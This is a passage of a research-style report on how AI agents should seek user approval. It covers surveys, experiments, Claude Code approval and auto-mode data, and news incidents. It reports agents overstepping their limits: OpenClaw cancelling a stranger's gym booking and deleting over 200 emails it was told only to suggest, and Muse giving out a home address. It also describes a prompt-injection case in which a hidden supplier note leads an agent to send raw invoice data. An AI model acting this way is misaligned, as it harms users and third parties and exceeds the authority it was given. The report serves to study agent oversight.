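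Users tried to protect themselves by limiting what they gave the agent, watching it work and stepping in when needed, or running it on a separate system. They also wanted better permission controls and standard limits on what agents could do. However, the researchers also list excessive confirmations as a drawback, because they disrupt people's work. The interviews cover early products such as OpenAI's Operator. Newer agents may choose the right item more often, which would weaken the case for checking every purchase, while each check would still be just as disruptive.

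Zhang, Chen and colleagues found their interviewees through social media, and 12 of the 14 were men. The two surveys about messages recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. None of these samples represents the general public, so a figure such as 63.7 per cent may be quite different for users as a whole.

### How software practitioners decide what to approve

Programmers answer more of agents' permission prompts than almost anyone. These prompts appear before an agent runs a command, changes a file or accesses an outside resource. The agent has chosen these steps to produce a result the programmer requested, such as a working feature. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited participants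 through professional contacts and social media and did not pay them, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents were most willing to approve when little could go wrong. Almost all, 98.1 per cent, were more likely to allow an agent to read something without changing it. Most were also more likely to approve if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2 per cent) or had clearly limited access (81.3 per cent). Trust in the tool or its maker mattered to 57 per cent, and safeguards against risky actions to 55.1 per cent. But 69.2 per cent were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3 per cent were less likely to approve a step that didn't fit the task.

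That last answer bears most directly on whether an agent should ask again. One interviewee would probably allow a step that made sense for the task and decline one that seemed unrelated. Another asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, even if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. These practitioners treat their own request as a reason to approve an action, but not as a sufficient reason when the action is destructive.

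In the same survey, 58.9 per cent of respondents said they would never allow an agent access to email or other personal information, so the question of whether it should pause before sending would not arise for them. However, the survey combined email and other personal information in one answer, and most respondents probably had coding agents in mind, which rarely need a mailbox. The figure is therefore weak evidence about people who have decided to let an agent handle their mail.

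Some people approve requests without reading them carefully. Although 70.1 per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully. A third skimmed requests, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

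The researchers conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines, and that software should not treat it as a lasting preference. An agent that stopped asking because its user had clicked "allow" 50 times might be creating a rule that the user never chose. The same caution applies to anyone inferring what users want from their clicks.

### When asking defeats the purpose

The practitioners also complained about prompts. One said that approvals "defeat the point of being faster" if they require a click every ten seconds. Another reads and approves each request by hand, and called the work exhausting. A third found that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it.

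People who object to frequent confirmation have a strong argument. If a user must confirm every step, they have to follow the work, understand each action and stay at the screen, so the agent saves them little more than typing. They are also objecting to how the agent handles work they requested, whereas many complaints about agents that act alone involve actions the user didn't request. One Reddit user complained that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the task by hand. But that user was supervising the agent because it kept departing from instructions, so fewer prompts would not have solved the problem.

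The low severity score for needless questions should not settle the issue either. Participants in that survey judged one kind of failure from a short story, and a single unnecessary question does little harm. Repeated questions do more harm because they cause approval fatigue, which also weakens the user's protection against the more serious failure.

The same person can hold both views. A student might want to see one email to a professor, which takes a few seconds, but hate approving each of the 40 file changes in a programming assignment. The results are consistent with this, though they come from different people. Almost all the students wanted to approve the email, while only 22.4 per cent of the practitioners, whose agents may need permission many times in one task, refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

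In the practitioner survey, 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over permissions or over what an agent could reach. At least some of them wanted fewer prompts. One respondent wanted to restrict an agent to chosen folders and tools so that they would not have to pay attention all the time. Interviewees suggested clearer risk levels and separate settings for each project. A similar share, 57.9 per cent, wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, which would help them find and repair a bad edit but would not let them undo a sent email.

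The regular users in *Babysitting AI Agents* tended to propose new permissions after an agent had exceeded its authority or asked at the wrong time. People who had only imagined a failure also favoured permissions, whereas those who had experienced one more often rewrote their instructions or checked the work by hand. One participant, whose agent had kept expanding a design, now agrees the scope with it before it writes any code and sets limits on time and repetition. The agent must also get approval before it enlarges the task or starts another expensive round of review.

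## What people do in experiments when an agent asks

When an agent asks before acting, the person still has to give it a useful answer. In several recent experiments, people responded to an agent's prompts or watched it work, and researchers recorded which actions they allowed. Yan's experiment is the closest to everyday use. Its 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry, and they supervised actions such as messages, purchases and deletions.

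### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited participants in August 2026 through UserTesting, a paid research service, and gave each of them $10 for about 11 minutes' work. They followed a scripted assistant through one day as it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals, such as replying to a dinner invitation, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly about the trip. Participants saw a plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but were not told which actions were overreach.

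Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, automatic review let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these rules and always ran.

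### Actions the user had requested

In the group that set standing rules, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for sending or publishing. Going by Yan's totals, two of the others chose "allow" and two chose "never". This isn't strong support for asking again before a requested message, because the same rule covered both the reply to the dinner host, which was part of the task, and a public post that nobody had requested. Someone who wanted the assistant to send the reply but never publish the post couldn't set a rule that did both, so "ask" was a natural compromise. The two who chose "never" blocked the reply along with the post.

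Participants' earlier answers suggest that many chose "ask" as a compromise. Before the simulated day, they had answered two questions about each kind of action. For spending, sending and deleting, one question described an action the user had requested and the other described one the user had not. Participants who later set rules had answered the two questions differently in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those 66 they chose "ask" as the rule. The figure of 31 out of 35 therefore probably overstates how many wanted the assistant to ask about a message they had requested.

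One of the earlier questions nearly matches the student's situation. The user has asked the assistant to get a message to a person they named, and must say whether it should send the message on its own, ask first or never send it. All 113 participants answered, but Yan does not report how many chose each answer. Those counts would be very direct evidence of what people outside the software industry prefer.

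The completion rates roughly show how people responded to prompts about requested actions. Participants who decided on everything allowed 94.1 per cent of the required actions, and so refused about 22 of 374. Three of the required actions were messages, to the dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, and this group answered 102 prompts about them. Even if all 22 refusals concerned messages, participants would have approved 80 of the 102.

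With automatic review, the only actions required by the tasks that participants were asked to approve were moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the ride and deleting the duplicate itinerary. The group's completion rate of 96.9 per cent implies participants refused about 15 of the 132 prompts about these actions, or one in nine. If real users did the same, asking again would change the outcome often enough to matter. But these participants had not chosen the goals and lost nothing by refusing. A traveller with a flight to catch has little reason to refuse a ride they requested, so some of the refusals may have been mistakes or general caution.

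#### Three messages sent without asking

Under automatic review, the agent sent all three requested messages without consulting the participant. OpenClaw also acted without consulting the students, yet the participants did not report a loss of control. They rated their control highly in all three designs, and Yan found no reliable difference between standing rules and either of the other designs.

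The ratings are weak evidence about the messages themselves. Each person rated control once, for the whole session, and people with automatic review had also answered ten prompts. Someone who disliked the assistant sending the reply could still have felt in control overall. This group had also been told in the instructions that the assistant would handle actions it judged to fit the request, so they had less reason to be surprised than the students did. Also, no real dinner host received a message.

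Yan did collect a better measure, but the paper doesn't include the results. At the end of the session, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." For the three messages that automatic review sent, these answers would come close to a direct test of delegation regret, because participants had requested the messages, nobody had asked them for approval, and the messages had already gone out.

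### Actions nobody had requested

The experiment's main results concern overreach. The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
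| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Not all of these approvals are errors. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but a user can decide when asked that a phone call to the airport is a good idea. The prompt has then worked as it should, because the user has authorised the action. It is harder to explain why more than a third of people would let an assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that had nothing to do with the trip. Some may have approved the deletion because the timesheet was not theirs.

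Standing rules gave the weakest protection, although participants had written the rules themselves. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. An "allow" rule let 15 of them run, and participants approved the other 133 at a prompt. Of the 35 participants, 33 approved at least one. In 56 cases, the prompt was for a kind of action that the participant had said before the session the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these.

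Approval fatigue does not explain the difference between the groups, because the people who answered the most prompts, 18 each, approved the smallest share of overreach. The difference arose partly because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if every overreach action that the rules settled counted as a refusal, participants with rules would still have approved 133 out of 245, or 54 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent among those who decided on everything. People who have set rules may assume that whatever still reaches them is probably safe, but the experiment didn't test this.

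Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules alone after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Without them, standing rules still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, compared with 20.1 points in the full sample. The difference between standing rules and automatic review was smaller, at 14.5 points, and was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

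Reducing the number of prompts also saved proportionally less time. People who decided on everything spent an average of 142.1 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Those with automatic review spent 120.0 seconds on ten, or 12 seconds each, probably because the model had removed the easy ones. People who set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but they spent 128.8 seconds in total, including the time to set the rules, which was not reliably different from deciding on everything. The saving from rules could grow over weeks of use, since people set them only once.

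### What the approval screen shows

Yan's participants could judge most actions from a short description, but sometimes an action looks exactly like what the user requested and is still wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the company's auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user did ask for a file to go to this auditor, and nothing in the file's name suggests a problem.

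The researchers tested four screens, each more informative or better organised than the one before. Each participant judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe, so every screen received 120 decisions about unsafe actions and 120 about legitimate ones.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
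| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The facts in the log, organised as a linked summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the plain prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. The log alone reduced that share by 22.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. In the invoice case, the linked summary quoted the user's original instruction and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The summary linked this statement to the steps that supported it, but participants had to notice for themselves that the statement conflicted with the instruction.

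It is uncertain whether the summary works better than the log. Participants approved 29 unsafe actions with the summary and 39 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the summary lowered the approval rate for unsafe actions by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

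Decisions took about twice as long with the fuller screens, and participants scored 43 and 44 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. They also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 with the summary compared with 10 with the plain prompt. Unsafe approvals may therefore have dropped partly because participants were more willing to refuse requests in general, though unsafe approvals fell by far more than legitimate ones.

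People were probably also more alert than they would be at home, because they had come to judge an agent's actions and half of those actions were unsafe. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The summaries they saw were also always correct. In real use, software would have to produce those summaries, and the researchers tested it on 120 cases in which an action broke the user's limits. It detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. A confident summary of a missed case could lead the user to approve the action.

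For the student's email, the plain prompt would be a box with only the question of whether the agent may email the professor. A preview is much better, because most of what could be wrong with an email is in its text. But suppose the agent's draft includes a teammate's complaint from the meeting notes, where the teammate also asked to keep it private. The preview would show the complaint but not that request, so a student who hadn't read the notes closely could approve the email without knowing that the teammate wanted privacy.

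A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use records of an agent's reasoning and actions. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, one of the designs in that study helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence. The linked summary did not have this effect, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the log.

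### When to ask during a long task

An agent can also ask before the last step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip or processing invoices. Almost all of them looked at the finished result and, if it was wrong, went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight were unhappy about checking only at the end.

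Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks to minimize the average time the whole task takes. Its inputs for each step are the chance that the agent gets the step right, the time a person takes to confirm the result so far, the time they take to inspect the step when looking for an error, and the time the agent takes to redo it.

For example, one of their tasks, filling an online shopping basket, had eight steps of about 20 seconds each. The researchers assumed that the agent would get each step right 87.5 per cent of the time, which gives it about a 34 per cent chance of getting all eight right (0.875⁸). Suppose the agent makes its first mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. The model weights savings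 like this one by how likely an error is at each step, and subtracts the time that the extra check takes. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for the next check from every point.

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. When the model chose where to place checks, tasks took 228.9 seconds on average, about 13.5 per cent less than the 264.7 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Of the participants, 81 per cent preferred the extra checks, and 77 per cent disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

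The time saved depended on when the agent made its error. Extra checks reduced task time by about 29 per cent if the error came early and by about 2 per cent if it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower if it came late. The agent was designed to make an error in six of each participant's seven tasks. Agents have since become more reliable, and the same model would schedule fewer checks for a better agent. The experiment therefore supports well-placed checks on error-prone work, but the figure of 13.54 per cent shouldn't be applied to current products.

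The experiment also doesn't show that an agent should ask before an irreversible action. Both versions included a check at the end, and every mistake could be fixed by spending more time. Unlike a shopping basket, which an agent can refill, an email can't be rewritten once the professor has received it. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Asking the student early about anything unclear could save a rewrite. It would still be worth showing the student the finished email, because the agent can introduce an error after the student has answered.

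### Getting used to prompts

The concern that people stop reading prompts long predates AI agents. Researchers call the effect habituation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often they see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises the main findings from earlier security research. In a field experiment published in 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent boxes without much thought when the boxes resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown during app installation. A 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt was more encouraging, because it found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

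This evidence is historical, and it concerns app permission screens, which differ from email previews. A permission screen describes what an app might do in general, technical terms, whereas a preview shows the user something specific that they care about. But both delay someone who has already decided what they want, whether that is to install an app or to have an agent send an email, so it is a poor moment to expect careful reading.

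*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer experiment that directly tested whether people pay attention to an agent's prompts. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

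Habituation could explain that decline, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers were also working in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was comparing prompts with a form of automatic review that it was about to make the default. Still, its users also approve nearly all prompts in real work, and the refusal rate could be much higher than the measured 13.6 per cent and prompts would still be poor protection.

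Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had approved 800 of those 937 and stopped only six commands that automatic review let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

This strongly supports using a model to catch dangerous commands, but not relying on it to judge the wording of the student's email. Automatic review in Yan's experiment likewise caught all seven overreach actions but let the three requested messages through.

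### Watching an agent and missing the problem

People might do better if they watched the agent work instead of answering isolated prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data or a false claim that a product was running out. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording or abandon the task, and letting the recording play counted as approval.

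Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their published rates show this in only ten. In two tasks, people fell for it more often when they supervised the agent, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. Only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by eight to ten percentage points.

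Some of the improvement probably came from Operator. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor in an earlier phase, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those 11 tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation at least 90 per cent of the time. Supervisors did worse in the five tasks where Operator had asked, avoiding it 25 to 82 per cent of the time, though they still did better than people working alone on four of the five.

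Supervision also changed what people paid attention to. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 per cent of those they did alone. Several ignored everything on the page except the product Operator had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice. People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they abandoned the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

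Participants almost always examined and confirmed the agent's actions when it explicitly asked them to, for example before it placed an order. They wanted to make consequential decisions themselves, especially about money, and leave the agent to fill in forms and search for information. One participant was happy for the agent to enter personal details but wanted it to pause whenever there was a product to choose. The agent's requests were much rarer than the prompts in Claude Code, which may be why people took them seriously, but no experiment has varied only the frequency of requests.

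People can examine an agent's action and still miss what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people oversaw agents' work, some of which contained defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A designer who measured only how long people spent checking, or how sure they felt, would have missed the problem.

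*Are You Sure?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger group of 303 people, who were widely susceptible to deception through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and easy ways to check. But these warnings would have to be rare to avoid approval fatigue.

### Wanting to be asked and checking well

Given these experiments, it is unsafe to assume that asking for confirmation will protect people just because they want to be asked. A product team needs evidence both that users want to be asked and that they check well when asked.

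Poor checking doesn't show that people are wrong to want a preview, though. Every experiment here scored participants on whether they caught something the researchers considered wrong, usually in work that was not their own. P18 worried about what context the email included or left out, and only P18 could say whether it needed changing. Someone who misses a suspicious command among 50 similar ones may still notice a sentence they would never write to their professor. None of these experiments gave people a message of their own to send and counted how many changed it, so it is still unknown how often a preview would help someone like P18.

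## Approval records and incidents from everyday use

Records of everyday product use show what people do with their own projects and accounts, whereas people in experiments usually supervise work that isn't theirs. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and describe programmers using Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve commands and file changes, so they answered a great many approval prompts.

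### How often people approve

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. Anthropic gave a figure of 97 per cent in August, when it announced that automatic review would become the default for most individual and team plans. It didn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not mean that users had become more willing to approve prompts.

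As of June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the people and actions that still had prompts.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the task plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. An email preview is more like a plan than a command, because it is ordinary prose and the user probably has opinions about it. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore gives some hope that people would read a preview and object to parts of it. But a plan comes before the work, when changing course is easy, and some users may reject one only to add a detail, which is roughly what P18 wanted to do with the email.

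Figures from other companies are scarce. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, automatic review blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions between mid-May and August. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the review is useful, but false alarms could explain much of that figure. In Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' work, automatic review wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

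### Good proposals or inattention

A high approval rate could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or that users have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic thinks both are happening, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands and many users probably click by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 times, 10 of the actions are dangerous, and users turn down 25 harmless ones because they would rather do something else. A user who spots every dangerous action approves 965 actions, or 96.5 per cent. A user who catches only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, approves about 974, or 97.4 per cent. The second user has let through eight or nine dangerous actions, but the two approval rates differ by less than a percentage point.

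Anthropic tried to identify which actions deserved a refusal by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review.

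Manual approval didn't stop all serious mistakes. The comparison between the two percentages is less certain, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude Code causes serious harm.

### What changes with experience

The student study left open whether people would still want to approve an agent's actions once they were used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence from programmers' use of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

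Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (the work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users about 9 per cent. The researchers think that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They also note that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approval, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Another possibility is that people who disliked working this way gave up long before their 750th session.

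People may also step in less often because the agent's work has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled.

Some users interrupted for reasons that resemble the students' wishes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 7 per cent, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code or putting it into service. In another 5 per cent, they changed the requirements partway through, the closest match in these records to P18's second thoughts. Such changes of mind may be more common than that, because a programmer can also wait for the agent to finish and then ask for something different.

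None of this applies easily to email. A programmer can watch an agent edit files for several minutes and stop it, but sending a message takes only a moment. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release.

### How rare irreversible actions are

The same study looked beyond Claude Code at 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the service other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 0.8 per cent of them as irreversible (the study's example is emailing a customer). An agent that asked before only these actions would interrupt someone once in every 125 actions on average. This is a good argument for asking about irreversible actions specifically, since the prompts could be rare enough for people to take seriously.

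Irreversible calls would be much more frequent for an email assistant than in the sample as a whole. An agent that reads four notes, looks up an address and sends an email has made one irreversible call out of six. The sample is made up of single tool calls, so a coding job with hundreds of small edits counts far more than a short errand, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the total. The classification is also uncertain, because even trained annotators often disagree about whether an action is reversible.

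Claude also classified 73 per cent of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit because, when they checked the classifications by hand, those with no human involved were nearly always right, but those with a human involved were sometimes wrong. The figure covers all actions together, so it doesn't show whether anyone approved the 0.8 per cent that were irreversible. Another company's software may also have added a check that Anthropic could not see.

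### When agents damage files

To study what happens when approval fails, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused their access to files. The title of their paper, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without asking. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered the data, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss.

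In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The researchers count 105 reports in which the user's review contributed to the problem, which implies that six involved both automatic approval and an unclear prompt.

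The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. They are 28 per cent of the total, and Anthropic found full automatic approval in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of Claude Code sessions, depending on the user's experience, so sessions without prompts are not clearly over-represented among the reports. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products and go back to 2024, but it is a reason not to assume that a prompt would have prevented the damage, and some of those users would have approved the same command.

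The 31 reports are more useful for design because they show that a user can be unable to give a sensible answer even when the agent asks. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows the user which files an agent has added, altered or deleted before the changes become permanent. Saving an email as a draft similarly lets the user check it before it is sent.

The study can't show how often people regret a deletion they ordered, because the researchers excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

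### Four incidents compared

News reports give more detail about what the user wanted. The table compares four incidents from 2026, starting with the one where the agent stayed closest to the user's request.

| Incident | What the user had asked for | Did the agent ask first? | Would a preview have helped? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse arranges a pickup (September) | To sell a keyboard | Not about this deal; the user had chosen "always allow" | Yes, if it showed the address and time | User's account and screenshots; Meta admitted a separate error |
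| OpenClaw removes someone from a gym waitlist (April, reported in August) | Whether he could move up the list | No | Yes, if it showed the effect on the other person | User's account |
| Gemini sends a text message (January) | Nothing, according to the user | Disputed | Probably, if it showed the recipient | User's account; Google suggested another explanation |
| OpenClaw deletes emails (February) | Suggestions, with no action until told | No | Yes, if software outside the model enforced it | User's account and screenshots |

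#### A sale and a gym class

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, had Meta's personal agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the arrangement.

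Robb had granted "always allow" permissions when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. But he thought Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. This is fairly direct evidence of what a user expected, though it comes from one person, who described it only after the event.

The Indian newspaper Mint points out that Robb had authorised the task but not every decision within it. One message showing him the price, address and pickup time would probably have prevented the visit, without making him approve every line of the bargaining. Robb's screenshots support his story but don't show why Muse treated the pickup as settled. Meta acknowledged a different error, in which Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item.

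The request in the gym case was even looser. An Australian user named Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, whether there was a way to move up. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent found the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

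Andrew had asked a question, and the agent treated it as an order. A preview would have helped only if it showed how the agent would move him up. Andrew would presumably have agreed to "Move you from fourth to third?", but "Cancel another customer's place?" would have stopped most people. Even his approval could not have made the cancellation legitimate, because the place belonged to somebody else. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, responded with a notice that recommends human review particularly where an agent may affect other users (ASD, 2026).

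The agency relied on press coverage, which is based on Andrew's account. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reports that he declined a BBC interview and deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why.

Anthropic's internal records contain similar but smaller misunderstandings. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. In both cases, a preview of exactly what the agent was about to delete or cancel would have given the user a good reason to stop it.

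Automatic review has trouble with this too. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, it let 17 per cent through. When it did, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to that particular action.

#### A text message and an inbox

In January 2026, a Gemini user in South Korea was discussing an imaginary plan to enter China illegally with the assistant. At five in the morning, a colleague the user was not close to received a text message containing a declaration that Gemini had written for the story. According to the user's account, reported by Kim in the newspaper Herald Business, Gemini suddenly announced that it would send the declaration, the user asked why, and Gemini sent it anyway.

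Google suggested that the user might already have pressed "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message. It said Gemini would not have sent it if the user had objected without pressing "yes" first. This explanation was a supposition, so it is still unclear whether Gemini acted without approval or the user approved by mistake. The Korea Herald reports that other users, mainly on Android phones, described unintended messages and even calls, but these reports are also the users' own accounts.

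If Google is right, the agent asked for confirmation, but that did not prevent the mistake. Someone making up a story could easily take "Shall I send it?" as part of it. The user had probably already seen the declaration, so showing the text again might not have helped much. A screen clearly separate from the conversation, showing the colleague's name, would have been much harder to misunderstand. Kim also reports criticism that there was no further safeguard after a mistaken "yes". An undo window would have suited this user, who was still looking at the screen and objected at once.

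In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, according to TechBriefly (2026). OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop, but AIChief notes that TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox.

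Yue had asked for the kind of preview that the students wanted, and the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. She called relying on that test a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The likely cause was compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text its model can handle. Her larger inbox apparently triggered compaction, which may have dropped her instruction not to act.

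Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports like Yue's, in which the user's instructions had disappeared from the agent's context during a long session. They observe that a better model alone can't follow an instruction it no longer has. This also weakens the popular advice to tell the agent in the prompt not to take irreversible actions without asking. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a plan, made after the gym incident, to add such a line to every prompt. The line may well help, but Yue had given an instruction much like it. A program that holds each deletion until the user approves it would have kept working after the model lost the instruction.

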